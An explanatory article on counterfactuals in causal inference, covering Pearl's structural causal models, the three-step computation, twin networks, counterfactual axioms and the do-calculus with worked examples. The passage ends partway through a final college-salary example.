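# Counterfactuals in causal inference: what they mean in structural causal models and the do-calculus, and why they are disputed

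## What is a counterfactual, and how does it differ from a claim about an action?

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "If I had taken the freeway, I would have got home earlier" or a court's finding that an injury would not have occurred but for the defendant's act. Philosophers have long puzzled over what could make such a statement true, since the situation it describes never happened. Causal inference, the study of how to draw conclusions about causes from data, now has a mathematical answer. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and his collaborators developed it from the 1990s onward, using systems of equations they called structural causal models. In these models, a counterfactual is a different kind of claim from one about the effect of an action, though the two can sound almost the same.

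A patient falls ill, takes a drug and recovers. Someone might want to know how often people who take the drug recover. A health official might want to know how many people would recover if doctors gave it to everyone. The patient might want to know whether they would have recovered without it.

Hospital records are enough to work out how often people who take the drug recover. They can mislead the official, though, because those people may differ from people who do not take it in ways that affect recovery. A randomised trial removes that difficulty by letting chance decide who gets the drug. The patient's question is harder than the other two, because the patient has already taken the drug, nobody can go back and withhold it, and a trial only compares groups.

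### The model

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define a structural causal model (SCM) as having four parts. The first is a set of modelled variables, such as the drug and the recovery. The second is a set of background factors, U, which represent everything outside the model that affects those variables. The third is a set of functions, one for each modelled variable, that determine its value from some of the other modelled variables and some of the background factors. The fourth is a probability distribution over the background factors, P(U), which describes how common each combination of them is in the population.

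Their worked example is close to the patient's case. X is 1 for people who take a drug, Y is 1 for people who survive (read it as recovery), and Z is 1 for people with a symptom, hypertension. There are four background factors, each either 0 or 1. U_r marks a natural resistance to the disease, which a quarter of the population has. U_z, U_x and U_y stand for other influences on the symptom, the prescription and the recovery, and they equal 1 with probability 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7. The equations come to this:

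- Z ← 1 if U_r = 1 and U_z = 1, otherwise 0
- X ← Z if U_x = 1, otherwise 1 − Z
- Y ← U_r if X = 1; if X = 0, Y ← 1 when U_r and U_y are equal and 0 when they differ

Only resistant people get the symptom, and nearly all of them do. Doctors prescribe the drug to people with the symptom and withhold it from the rest, except that one time in ten they do the reverse. With the drug, all resistant people recover and nobody else does. Without it, 70 percent of resistant people and 30 percent of the others recover. The example is unrealistic, but a reader can work out every probability in it by hand.

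A unit is one case, here one patient, and an SCM identifies it with one setting u of all the background factors. Given u, the equations determine everything else about the case. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) explain in the textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics* why u can reasonably stand for a person. Someone's salary, address, schooling and countless other properties are too many to list in a model, but together they single that person out, and u represents them all.

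Suppose Ann is a unit with all four factors equal to 1, and Ben is the same except that his U_y is 0. Both have the symptom, take the drug and recover, so they look the same in the hospital's records.

An intervention, which Pearl writes do(x), sets X to the value x from outside. This replaces X's own equation with the constant x and leaves the other equations and P(U) unchanged, giving a modified model, M_x. The potential response Y_x(u) is the value that Y takes for unit u in M_x. Under do(X = 0), which withholds the drug from everyone, Ann's response Y_0 is 1 and Ben's is 0, so Ann would have recovered without the drug and Ben would not. A unit's potential response to the treatment it actually received is its observed outcome, because setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. Statisticians call this the consistency rule.

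Researchers seldom know the equations of a real disease, but they may be able to defend a causal diagram, which has an arrow into each variable from the variables that appear in its equation. In the drug example, arrows run from Z to X and from X to Y. A dashed two-headed arrow joins Z and Y because they share the background factor U_r. The diagram shows which variables depend on which, but not the form of the dependence. Its assumptions lie in the missing arrows, as Pearl (2019) points out about a similar diagram in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*. Here, there is no arrow from Z to Y because we assume that the symptom has no direct effect on recovery.

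### The three levels

We can now express all three questions about the drug exactly, using x for taking it, x' for not taking it, y for recovering and y' for not recovering.

P(y | x) is the ordinary conditional probability that a person who takes the drug recovers. In the example, 29 percent of people take the drug and 21.5 percent take it and recover, so P(y | x) is 0.74. Among people who do not take it, the recovery rate is 0.32, so the drug appears to help.

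P(y | do(x)) is the probability of recovery, y, if doctors gave the drug to everyone, computed in the modified model M_x. Only resistant people recover on the drug, and they are a quarter of the population, so this probability is 0.25. If doctors withheld the drug from everyone, it would be 0.40, so the drug does harm on average. The drug looks helpful in the records because doctors had mostly been giving it to people with the symptom, all of whom have the resistance, so the takers did well largely because of who received it.

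The probability that this patient needed the drug is P(Y_x' = y' | x, y), the probability that a patient who took the drug and recovered would not have recovered without it. Pearl calls this the probability of necessity. Anyone who took the drug and recovered must have the resistance, and 30 percent of resistant people, like Ben, don't recover without the drug, so the equations give 0.30. In more complicated models, computing this probability takes three steps, the first of which is to infer what we can about the background factors from the known facts.

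The three levels of the causal hierarchy, which Pearl also calls the ladder of causation, are observing, intervening and asking what would have been. Pearl puts counterfactuals at the top because a model that can answer them can also answer the other two kinds of question, while the reverse does not hold. No amount of passive data settles what an action would do, and experimental results alone do not settle what would have happened to people already treated.

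Counterfactuals need their own notation, even though Y_x(u) is defined by the same surgery on the equations as do(x), because they can involve two values of the same outcome and the do-notation has only one symbol for it. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell illustrate this with a driver who takes a surface street, Sepulveda Boulevard, gets stuck in traffic, arrives an hour later and thinks, "I should have taken the freeway." The driver wants to use the hour on Sepulveda to estimate the time on the freeway, since it suggests heavy traffic that day. But an expression for the expected driving time given do(freeway) and a driving time of one hour uses the same variable for the time to be estimated and the time already known. Subscripts distinguish the two, with Y_1 for the time on the freeway and Y_0 for the time on Sepulveda. The driver's question then becomes the expected value of Y_1 given that X =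 0 (the driver took Sepulveda) and Y_0 = 1 hour.

An interventional expression can also condition on observed facts, as in P(y | do(x), z), but those facts belong to the same course of events as the action. For example, a doctor gives a drug, observes z, and then predicts y. The driver's question instead involves two courses of events that cannot both happen.

*Causal Inference*, a review of the field's main frameworks by Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), illustrates the difference with a bet taken from an earlier textbook. Someone offers you $10,000 if you correctly predict a coin flip. You guess heads and lose. Averaged over the ways the coin might land, the effect of guessing heads instead of tails is zero, since either guess wins half the time. This is a claim about the action. The counterfactual holds fixed the way the coin did land. Since you guessed heads and lost, it must have landed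 tails, so guessing tails would have made you $10,000 richer.

The machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár explains the same idea with twins in his tutorial *Causal Inference 3*. Each person in the actual world has an imagined twin with identical background factors, in a world where an intervention has changed one thing. A counterfactual predicts something about the unobserved twin from what we know of the observed one. Huszár adds that averaging the counterfactual probabilities over the whole population gives the interventional probability. In the drug example, if everyone had taken the drug, 74 percent of the actual takers and about 5 percent of the others would have recovered. Weighting these figures by the size of the two groups gives the interventional probability of 0.25.

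### Two uses of the word

The word "counterfactual" has different meanings in different books on causal inference. Many statisticians and epidemiologists use it for any potential outcome, which is their name for a potential response. Hernán and Robins do so in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024). In their opening example, Zeus receives a heart transplant and dies within five days, but he would have lived without it. They call both his death with the transplant and his survival without it "potential outcomes" or "counterfactual outcomes", so the term "counterfactual" covers even what actually happened to him. They explain that some authors prefer "potential" because either outcome could come to be observed, while others prefer "counterfactual" because the outcome may never occur.

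Imbens and Rubin are stricter in *Causal Inference for Statistics, Social, and Biomedical Sciences*, where they speak of potential outcomes throughout and reserve "counterfactual" for the one that did not occur once the treatment was given. Pearl uses the word both ways. His textbook with Glymour and Jewell calls Y_x(u) itself "the counterfactual", while the top level of his hierarchy is for expressions that combine what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable, researchers apply the word to inputs. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) documents this use, in which the counterfactual is the change in the inputs that would have produced the desired result.

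Whether a randomised trial measures counterfactuals depends on how the word is defined. If every potential outcome is a counterfactual, the trial does measure them, because it estimates the averages of Y_1 and Y_0. If the word covers only statements that combine incompatible settings of the same unit, those averages are claims about actions, not counterfactuals. Below, "counterfactual claim" has the narrower sense, and Y_x(u) on its own is called a potential response.

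Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, make nearly the same distinction in statisticians' terms. They place a quantity at the intervention level if it depends only on the distribution of each potential outcome taken separately. They place it at the counterfactual level if it depends on how the outcomes are jointly distributed in the same people, nests one hypothetical setting inside another, or concerns a single individual.

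Researchers differ on whether to classify the effect of treatment on the treated as a counterfactual claim or a claim about an action. This common quantity compares how the people who took a treatment fared with how those same people would have fared without it. In the drug example, 74 percent of takers recover, and the equations imply that 60 percent of them would have recovered without the drug, so it helped the people who took it even though it would harm the population as a whole. The expression has the form of a counterfactual, since it joins the fact of having taken the drug with the outcome of not taking it. Wu and Wang place it at the intervention level because it needs only the separate distributions of the two outcomes among the treated. They add that the two conventions imply no disagreement about how to estimate it. The narrower sense adopted above follows the form of the expression,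 so this section treats it as a counterfactual claim.

### Where the ideas came from

The idea of potential outcomes dates to 1923, when the statistician Jerzy Neyman, then signing as Splawa-Neyman, was working out how to compare crop varieties across the plots of a field. In a paper later published in English as *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (1990), he imagined a table of the yield that every variety would give on every plot. The farmer sees only one of these yields per plot. Neyman's formula for the uncertainty of the comparison included the correlation between the yields of two varieties on the same plot. This correlation could not be estimated from any data, so he advised setting it to 1 and accepting that the estimated uncertainty might be too large. The correlation is a counterfactual quantity in the narrow sense, though the term was not yet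 in use. Donald Rubin extended the scheme from experiments to observational data in 1974.

Structural equations have a separate history. The geneticist Sewall Wright drew diagrams with causal arrows around 1920 and calculated correlations from them. In 1943 the economist Trygve Haavelmo used changes to a model's equations to represent interventions in an economy. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, credits him as the first to see that economic models could guide policy. Robert Strotz and Herman Wold proposed in 1960 "wiping out" the equation of the variable that a policy controls. Pearl traces his own version of this idea to a 1991 lecture by the philosopher Peter Spirtes, in which a slide showed how a causal diagram changes when someone manipulates a variable.

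Pearl took the notation Y_x(u) from Neyman and Rubin and defined it using Haavelmo's equations. He called the theory "structural" in honour of the econometricians, and prefers it to the best-known philosophical account, David Lewis's 1973 explanation of counterfactuals in terms of possible worlds.

Most parts of this construction have critics. The statistician Philip Dawid objected in 2000 to the counterfactual level itself. One worry is whether counterfactuals can be tested, and Bareinboim and colleagues concede that no conceivable experiment could revive patients who died without the drug and give it to them. An SCM also assigns Ben a definite outcome without the drug, as though chance played no part in his illness. Beckers, in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), argues that even simple cases produce nondeterministic models that no realistic deterministic model can extend, and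 that Pearl's definition therefore cannot apply everywhere. The equations also let a researcher set any variable to any value, whether or not an action could do so, while Imbens and Rubin reject "she has long hair because she is a girl" as ill-defined because it names no action. It is hard to see how a supposition could guide a choice if it corresponds to nothing anyone could do. Some doubt that choices need counterfactuals at all. Dawid's framework, as Wang and colleagues describe it, deals only with decisions, observations and consequences, and *Causality in the human niche* (2025) treats the practical importance of the distinction between interventions and counterfactuals as largely an open question. The doubt is strongest in medicine, where a drug can raise the average recovery rate and still kill people who would have lived without it. Statisticians disagree about whether a doctor choosing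 a treatment should count those deaths separately.

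## How does a structural causal model work out what would have happened?

Most of these objections concern whether an SCM can represent the world accurately. Once an SCM is fully specified, calculating a counterfactual is uncontroversial and takes little more than algebra. Pearl divides the calculation into three steps. Abduction uses the known facts to infer the background factors of the case. Action replaces the equation for the variable we suppose to be different. Prediction solves the changed equations using the inferred background factors. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, compares these steps to explaining the past, bending the course of history as little as possible, and predicting the future from there.

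### A student's exam score

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell work through the steps for a student called Joe. His school runs a pilot programme and draws lots to decide how much time each student spends in after-school remedial sessions. X is the time in sessions, H is the amount of homework and Y is the exam score. All three are in standard deviations above the average student, so a value of 0 means average. The equations are:

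- X ← U_X
- H ← 0.5X + U_H
- Y ← 0.7X + 0.4H + U_Y

The background terms are independent of one another and average zero. U_H covers whatever makes a student do more or less homework than we would expect from the sessions, and U_Y covers everything else that affects the exam.

Joe has X = 0.5, H = 1 and Y = 1.5. What would he have scored if he had doubled his homework to H = 2? ("Doubled" is loose on this scale. It means two standard deviations above average instead of one.)

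We do abduction by solving the equations for Joe's U terms. U_X is 0.5. U_H is what remains of his homework after subtracting the part due to the sessions, 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. U_Y is what remains of his score after subtracting the parts due to the sessions and homework, 1.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.75. So Joe does more homework than we would predict from his sessions, and he scores higher than we would predict from his sessions and homework together.

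In the action step, we replace the equation for H with H ← 2. The equations for X and Y stay the same. Joe's time in sessions does not change either, because sessions influence homework and not the other way round.

Prediction gives 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.75 = 1.90.

Joe's counterfactual score of 1.90 differs from two averages that the school could estimate by assigning homework at random. The first, E[Y | do(H = 2)], is the average score if the school made every student do that much homework. Sessions and U_Y both average zero across the school, so it is 0.4 × 2 = 0.80. The second, E[Y | do(H = 2), X = 0.5], is the average under the same policy among students who had as much time in sessions as Joe, and it is 0.35 + 0.80 = 1.15. Joe's counterfactual score is higher than 1.15 by his U_Y of 0.75, which we know only because we saw his exam score after the homework he really did.

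The do-expression can't represent the student's actual score, just as it couldn't represent the driver's hour on Sepulveda. If we add Y = 1.5 to the conditions, we pick out students who did the extra homework and still scored 1.5.

Joe gains 0.4, as the average student would from the same change, because everybody responds alike in a linear model. So his counterfactual score is his actual score plus the average effect. Pearl notes that in linear systems, experiments that can estimate the average effect of an action can therefore estimate this sort of counterfactual too. In other models, the gain depends on the person's background factors, and this method fails.

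The answer also depends on which equation we replace. Suppose we replace only the equation for X, setting X = 1 so that Joe spends more time in sessions. The equation for H still holds, so his homework rises to 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25 and his score to 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.95. The counterfactual "if Joe had spent more time in sessions" therefore includes the extra homework those sessions would have prompted.

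The supposed value can vary from person to person. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell mention a policy of adding 5 mg/l to every patient's current insulin level. The notation do(x) sets everyone to the same value, so it cannot express this policy directly. The three steps can, because abduction recovers each patient's own level and the action step then adds 5 mg/l to it.

This calculation assumes that the background factors would have been the same. If the extra homework had made Joe sleep less, and sleep is one of the factors in U_Y, then his U_Y would not have stayed at 0.75. The model would then need to include sleep as a variable with its own equation.

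### When the facts leave the case uncertain

Joe's three measurements were enough to determine three unknowns. Usually we know less, and many settings of the background factors fit the facts. Abduction then gives each setting u a probability, P(u | e), where e stands for the facts, so the answer to the counterfactual question is also a probability.

In a smaller model from the same textbook, a single background factor U equals 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The equations are X ← U and Y ← X + U, so Y is 2, 4 or 6. Suppose we know only that somebody's Y is above 2, and we want the probability that it would have been higher if X had been 3. Since Y is above 2, U can't be 1, so it is 2 with probability 2/3 or 3 with probability 1/3. With X set to 3, Y would rise from 4 to 5 if U is 2, and stay at 6 if U is 3. The probability that Y would have been higher is therefore 2/3. Before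 we learned anything about the person, it would have been 5/6.

Bareinboim and colleagues state the general formula:

P(Y_x = y, …, Z_w = z) = the sum of P(u) over every u for which Y_x(u) = y, …, and Z_w(u) = z

To find the probability of a counterfactual expression, we take each setting u of the background factors and solve the equations once for every supposition in the expression. We then add up the probabilities of the settings in which all the responses come out as stated. The suppositions can conflict with one another, because a single u determines what would happen under each of them. In the model above, the probability that Y would be above 3 with X = 2 and below 4 with X = 1 is 1/3, since only U = 2 meets both conditions. To find a conditional probability, such as the chance of y under treatment x given the facts e, we divide the sum for settings that satisfy both e and y under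 x by the sum for settings that satisfy e.

In the drug example, we can ask how many of the patients who did not take the drug and did not recover would have recovered if they had taken it. Out of 10,000 patients, 2,500 have the natural resistance. Doctors leave 350 of these untreated, and 105 of the 350 fail to recover. Of the 7,500 patients without the resistance, 6,750 go untreated and 4,725 of them fail to recover. So in the abduction step, we find that only 105 of the 4,830 untreated patients who did not recover, about 2 percent, are resistant. We then set X to 1, which means that these patients take the drug. Since only resistant people recover on the drug, about 2 percent of these patients would have recovered, compared with 25 percent of the whole population.

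In the same counts, the doctors left 7,100 patients untreated. Of these, 2,270 recovered, but only the 350 resistant ones would have recovered on the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that the doctors were good at choosing whom to treat.

Skipping abduction and using the effect of the action as the counterfactual can give a very wrong answer, as an example in *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) shows. A fire needs both a struck match and oxygen. Suppose each occurs half the time and, without intervention, they always occur together. If we intervene to strike a match, we get a fire half the time. But suppose nobody struck a match and there was no fire. Since the two occur together, there was no oxygen either, so the probability that striking a match would have started a fire is zero.

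Abduction has to use all the relevant facts, and Pearl leaves one out in a variant where the match and the oxygen are independent. He defines the quantity he wants as the probability that a match would have started a fire, given that there was no match and no fire, but he updates only on the absence of fire and gets 1/3. That is the right answer for someone who knows only that nothing burned. If we also use the fact that nobody struck a match, the answer is 1/2, because the missing match fully explains the missing fire and leaves oxygen as likely as it was before. His broader point that abduction is needed still holds, since the example where match and oxygen go together gives zero whether or not we use the missing match.

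The abduction step must use only what actually happened, not the supposition. Pearl explains this with two sentences he credits to the philosopher Ernst Adams. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". In the first, we treat Oswald's innocence as evidence, keep the fact that Kennedy died, and infer another killer. In the second, we use what actually happened to work out the circumstances in Dallas, then change what Oswald did and leave open whether Kennedy dies.

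### The twin network

Summing over every setting of the background factors soon becomes unmanageable, because thirty yes-or-no factors have more than a billion settings. Updating the factors one at a time does not work either, because the observed facts can make independent factors correlated. In the drug example, the resistance U_r and the other influence on recovery, U_y, start out independent. But among untreated patients who did not recover, exactly one of the two factors is 1, so you can work out either value from the other.

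In 1994 Balke and Pearl showed how to compute counterfactuals with existing methods. They draw the causal diagram twice, once for what happened and once for what would have happened, and the two copies share the same background factors. The second copy corresponds to the imagined twin in Huszár's tutorial. In that copy, they delete the arrows into the variable that the supposition sets and fix the variable at its supposed value. The result is an ordinary Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Once the facts are entered in the first copy, standard algorithms can compute the probability of the outcome in the second.

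*Probabilistic Counterfactuals*, a set of university course notes, applies the method to a firing squad. Two soldiers fire at a prisoner if they get the order, and the first may also fire because he is nervous. One shot is enough to kill. Given that the first soldier fired, would the prisoner have died if that soldier had not?

In the twin network, the actual and supposed copies share the order and the first soldier's nerves. In the supposed copy, no arrow leads into the first soldier's action, because we set it to "does not fire". The second soldier still obeys the order, and the prisoner dies if he fires. Suppose the order comes half the time, and nerves make the first soldier fire one time in ten, whether or not there is an order. He then fires 55 percent of the time. There is an order in 50 of every 55 cases where he fires, so seeing him fire raises the probability of an order from 0.50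 to about 0.91. Because both copies share the order, the probability that the prisoner would have died had the first soldier not fired is also about 0.91. If we don't know what the first soldier did and ask what would happen if someone kept him from firing, the probability that the prisoner dies is 0.50.

Having two copies of each variable also makes clear whether a fact held before or after the supposed change. In a model from Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, salary depends only on skill, which comes from college and work experience. Suppose each adds one point of skill, each point is worth one unit of salary, and half of all people have been to college and half have work experience, independently. What would people whose skill is now 1 earn if they had gone to college? Half of them did go and would still earn 1. The rest got their skill from experience and would earn 2 with college, so the average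 is 1.5. By contrast, E[Y | do(college), skill = 1] is the average salary of people whose skill is 1 after everyone has been to college, which is 1. In the twin network, the fact that skill is 1 belongs to the actual copy for the first question and to the supposed copy for the second.

Balke and Pearl then analyzed structural equation models in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (1995). They were concerned with policies that set a variable, such as a price, which other parts of the system used to determine.

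### The rules that counterfactuals obey

Answers computed this way from the same model must be consistent with one another. Three rules capture most of what this requires. Galles and Pearl introduced and named them, and Halpern (2000) restated them in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* in the form below. Y_xw(u) is the value of Y for unit u when we set X to x and W to w.

- Composition: if W_x(u) = w and Y_x(u) = y, then Y_xw(u) = y.
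- Effectiveness: X_xw(u) = x.
- Reversibility: if Y_xw(u) = y and W_xy(u) = w, then Y_x(u) = y.

Effectiveness means that a variable set to a value takes that value. Composition means that if a variable would have taken some value anyway, forcing it to take that value changes nothing else. For example, with X set to 1, Joe's homework is 1.25 and his score is 1.95. If we set X to 1 and also set his homework to 1.25, his score is still 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.95.

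The consistency rule, that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing, is a special case of composition. Composition holds whatever we have already set, even if we have set nothing. If we drop the setting of X from composition and replace W with X, we get the rule that if X(u) = x and Y(u) = y, then Y_x(u) = y.

Setting X to its actual value leaves every variable unchanged, which also follows directly from the equations. A unit's actual values satisfy every equation in the model. If X is x among those values, they also satisfy the replacement equation X ← x, so they solve the modified model M_x. A model without feedback has exactly one solution for each u, so the actual values are the only solution of M_x. For example, setting Joe's homework to its actual value of 1 gives 0.35 + 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.5, his actual score.

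Consistency connects potential responses to data. It lets us say that 74 percent of those who took the drug would recover on the drug, because 74 percent of them did. Researchers who start from potential outcomes, as Rubin did, have to assume consistency. In an SCM it is a theorem, though that does not settle whether it holds for a real treatment that comes in several versions.

Reversibility is valid only for models whose equations always have exactly one solution, with or without an intervention. Suppose two friends each go to a party exactly when the other does. If we made either one go, the other would go too, and reversibility then implies that both go without any intervention. But they might both stay at home, because their equations have two solutions. When there is only one solution, if "both go" solves the equations, then both go.

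When there is no feedback, reversibility follows from the other properties. If Y comes before W in the causal order, setting W cannot affect Y, so Y_x(u) is the same as Y_xw(u), which is y. If W comes first, setting Y cannot affect W, so W would be w under X = x alone. Then, by composition, also setting W to w changes nothing, so Y_x(u) is again y.

The rule also requires Y and W to be different variables, a condition that went unnoticed for years. Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, points out that it is missing from both Galles and Pearl's version and his own earlier one. If W is Y, the two premises reduce to the claim that Y is y when we set it to y. This is always true, so the rule would let us conclude that Y takes any value we like.

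### Is the list of rules complete?

Galles and Pearl (1998), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Causal Counterfactuals*, proved that the axioms of composition and effectiveness are sound and complete for models without feedback. This means that everything we can derive from the two axioms holds in every such model, and that we can derive from them every law of counterfactuals that holds in all such models.

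In their completeness proof, Galles and Pearl assumed a single causal order of the variables, known in advance, and built it into an extra axiom. They also relied on two rules, that a variable takes some value and that it never takes two, which their formal language could not express because it had no "or" or "not". Halpern confirmed their result and proved completeness in a richer language for all models without feedback, whatever their causal order. He replaced the fixed order with an axiom that rules out feedback loops, in which a variable affects itself through other variables.

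He also proved completeness for models that may have feedback but always have exactly one solution, and for these the list must include reversibility. In one of his examples, X and Y can each be −1, 0 or 1, and the equations are X ← Y and Y ← −X. Each variable depends on the other, but the only solution is that both are 0, and setting either one determines the other. For models with several solutions, or none, he needed a language that distinguishes what holds in some solution from what holds in all of them. A weaker form of reversibility holds for these models. In the case of the two friends, it guarantees only that both going is one possible outcome.

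These theorems concern definite statements about a unit whose background factors are given. Bareinboim and colleagues report that Ibeling and Icard extended the axioms to probabilities in 2020. There was some confusion about how the rules relate to Lewis's account, which is based on closest possible worlds. The two can differ on reversibility.

### What the procedure needs

The three steps use the equations and the probabilities of the background factors. Pearl says that if we lack either one, we may still be able to work out the effects of actions, but not counterfactuals in general. A causal diagram doesn't include the equations or the probabilities. In Joe's case, it would show that sessions affect homework and that both affect the exam, but that isn't enough to calculate his U_Y or to work out his exam score with a different amount of homework.

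Two models can have the same diagram and predict the same average effects, yet give different counterfactual answers. Suppose U_Y changes how much a student gets out of homework, so that Y ← 0.7X + 0.4H + U_Y × H. The diagram is unchanged, and since U_Y averages zero, the average score under do(H = 2) is still 0.80. Joe's U_Y is still 0.75 because his H is 1, but with H = 2 he would now have scored 0.35 + 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.65 instead of 1.90. A school could tell these two models apart, because the second predicts that scores spread out among students who do a lot of homework. Other pairs of models predict the same results for every experiment but give different answers about what would have happened to a particular person.

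Balke and Pearl (1994) state the limit in general terms in *Counterfactual Probabilities*. We can calculate a counterfactual probability exactly if we have a probability distribution over the mechanisms, but we can calculate only an upper and a lower bound if we have just the conditional probabilities of the variables we can observe.

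## What can the do-calculus derive, and where does it stop?

We can often work out the effect of an action from a set of records and a causal diagram, without the equations that the three-step calculation needs. In 1995 Pearl published three rules for this, called the do-calculus. Each rule lets us rewrite one interventional expression as another, provided the diagram meets a certain condition. If we can rewrite P(y | do(x)) until no "do" is left, we can calculate the effect from the records. The effect is then identifiable, which means that every model that has that diagram and fits those records gives the same answer.

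### Reading independence off a diagram

The conditions in the rules all use d-separation, a test for whether a diagram guarantees that two variables are independent given the values of certain others.

A path between two variables is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point. If a variable M on the path passes an influence along (A → M → B) or is a common cause (A ← M → B), the path carries an association between A and B, and knowing M blocks it. If both arrows point into M (A → M ← B), the path carries no association until we learn M or something that M affects. This is why the natural resistance and the other influence on recovery became correlated among untreated patients who did not recover. A dashed two-headed arrow counts as a hidden common cause.

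A set of known variables d-separates A from B if it blocks every path between them. A and B are then independent, given those variables, in every model that has the diagram.

### The three rules

In the rules below, X, Y, Z and W are separate sets of variables. X and W can be empty.

- Rule 1, adding or dropping an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the diagram without the arrows into X.
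- Rule 2, exchanging an action for an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the diagram without the arrows into X and without the arrows out of Z.
- Rule 3, adding or dropping an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the diagram without the arrows into X and without the arrows into Z. But we keep the arrows into any member of Z that still affects a member of W once the arrows into X are gone.

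All three rules remove the arrows into X because do(x) has already overridden X's causes. Rule 2 also removes the arrows out of Z, and with them Z's effect on Y, so any association that remains must come from somewhere else, such as a common cause. If none remains, seeing z tells us as much about Y as setting z does. Rule 3 instead removes the arrows into Z, which leaves only the routes by which Z could affect Y. If there are none, setting Z makes no difference to Y. The exception covers cases where W is a consequence of Z, because the people who show w after we set Z may not be the same people who show w when we leave Z alone.

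### Adjusting for a common cause

We can use the rules to find the effect of the drug from the hospital records alone. In that diagram, arrows run from the symptom Z to the drug X and from X to recovery Y, and a two-headed arrow joins Z and Y. Writing Σ_z for a sum over the values of Z, the derivation takes three steps:

- P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)), by ordinary probability.
- This equals Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | do(x)), by Rule 2. Without the arrow from X to Y, the only path between them is X ← Z ↔ Y, and knowing Z blocks it.
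- This equals Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z), by Rule 3. Without the arrow into X, the only path from X to Z runs through Y, where two arrows meet, and we have not conditioned on Y.

The records contain every quantity in the last line. The symptom occurs in 23.75 percent of patients. Among patients who take the drug, everyone with the symptom recovers and about 1.6 percent of the others do, so the formula gives a recovery rate of 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016, or 0.25. Without the drug, 70 percent of patients with the symptom recover and about 31 percent of the others do, and the formula gives 0.40. These are the same figures we got from the equations, but this time we didn't use the equations. The calculation does require that doctors sometimes departed from their usual practice. If every patient with the symptom had taken the drug, the records would contain no recovery rate for untreated patients with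 the symptom.

This formula is called back-door adjustment. It works for any set Z that contains nothing X affects and that blocks every path from X to Y beginning with an arrow into X.

The last step relies on X not affecting Z. Suppose Z were instead a result of recovery, such as going home early, making the diagram X → Y → Z. Pearl's (2015) *Conditioning on Post-treatment Variables* uses a chain like this to show that Rule 2 would still let us replace P(y | do(x), z) with P(y | x, z). But P(z | do(x)) would no longer equal P(z), because the drug changes how many patients go home early. Adjusting for Z would give the wrong effect.

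The rules also solve problems that adjustment does not. One example comes from the statisticians David Cox and Nanny Wermuth. Patients receive a randomised treatment X, then take a test whose result, W, depends on X and on an unmeasured factor that also affects the outcome Y. Doctors choose a further treatment Z in response to the test. We want the distribution of Y when we set both treatments, P(y | do(x), do(z)). In a 2015 blog post on "indirect confounding", Pearl derives it in a few lines as Σ_w P(y | x, w, z) P(w | x). Cox and Wermuth had doubted whether such a "virtual intervention" accurately represents a real one. Pearl replied that the calculus predicts the effects of interventions from causal assumptions already in the diagram. That answers the doubt about the rules, but a derivation from a wrong diagram can still give a wrong prediction.

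### What the rules can and cannot reach

Pearl conjectured that the three rules could derive every effect that the diagram and the records determine. Two pairs of researchers proved this independently in 2006, in conference papers that went online in 2012. Huang and Valtorta (2012), in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, started from an algorithm they had already proved complete, meaning that it finds a formula for P(y | do(x)) whenever one exists and otherwise reports failure. They showed that the rules and ordinary probability can reproduce each of its steps. They also found that Rule 1 is redundant, because whenever its condition holds, we can use Rule 2 to turn the observation z into an action and then Rule 3 to drop the action.

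Shpitser and Pearl gave the other proof and extended it to effects within a group, P(y | do(x), z). Their *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) also showed that an earlier algorithm for such effects was unsound, since it returned a formula in a case where no correct formula exists.

The simplest effect that the rules cannot derive is that of X on Y when an unmeasured factor U affects both. To prove that an effect cannot be derived, Shpitser and Pearl construct two models that produce the same records but different results when we intervene. Let U be a fair coin flip and let X copy it in both models. In the first, Y is 1 when X and U differ and 0 otherwise. In the second, Y is always 0. Since X always equals U, Y is 0 in every record under both models. But if we set X to 1, Y is 1 half the time in the first model and never in the second, so no formula that uses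 only the records can be right for both.

When the rules cannot derive a causal effect, no other method can derive it from the same diagram and data. A researcher can still make progress with an experiment or a further assumption, such as that all the equations are linear. The rules' conditions also cannot be weakened. A lemma in *Front-door Reducibility* (2025) shows that if a diagram does not meet a rule's condition, the rule's equality fails in some model with that diagram.

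### A calculus without a symbol for counterfactuals

The do-calculus deals only with interventional claims and has no symbol for a counterfactual. In the notation of potential responses, P(y | do(x), w) means P(Y_x = y | W_x = w), so every variable in it has the same subscript. The driver's question needed two different subscripts. The underlying SCM gives both kinds of expression their meaning, but the three rules and the completeness proofs cover only expressions that can be written in do-notation.

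The college example shows how much this leaves out. Let college X and talent U (which replaces work experience) be independent, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Skill is Z = X + U and salary is Y = 10Z. How does college affect the salary of people whose skill is 1?

If we ask with do-expressions, college seems to do nothing:

- E[Y | do(X = 0), Z = 1] = 10
- E[Y | do(X = 1), Z = 1] = 10

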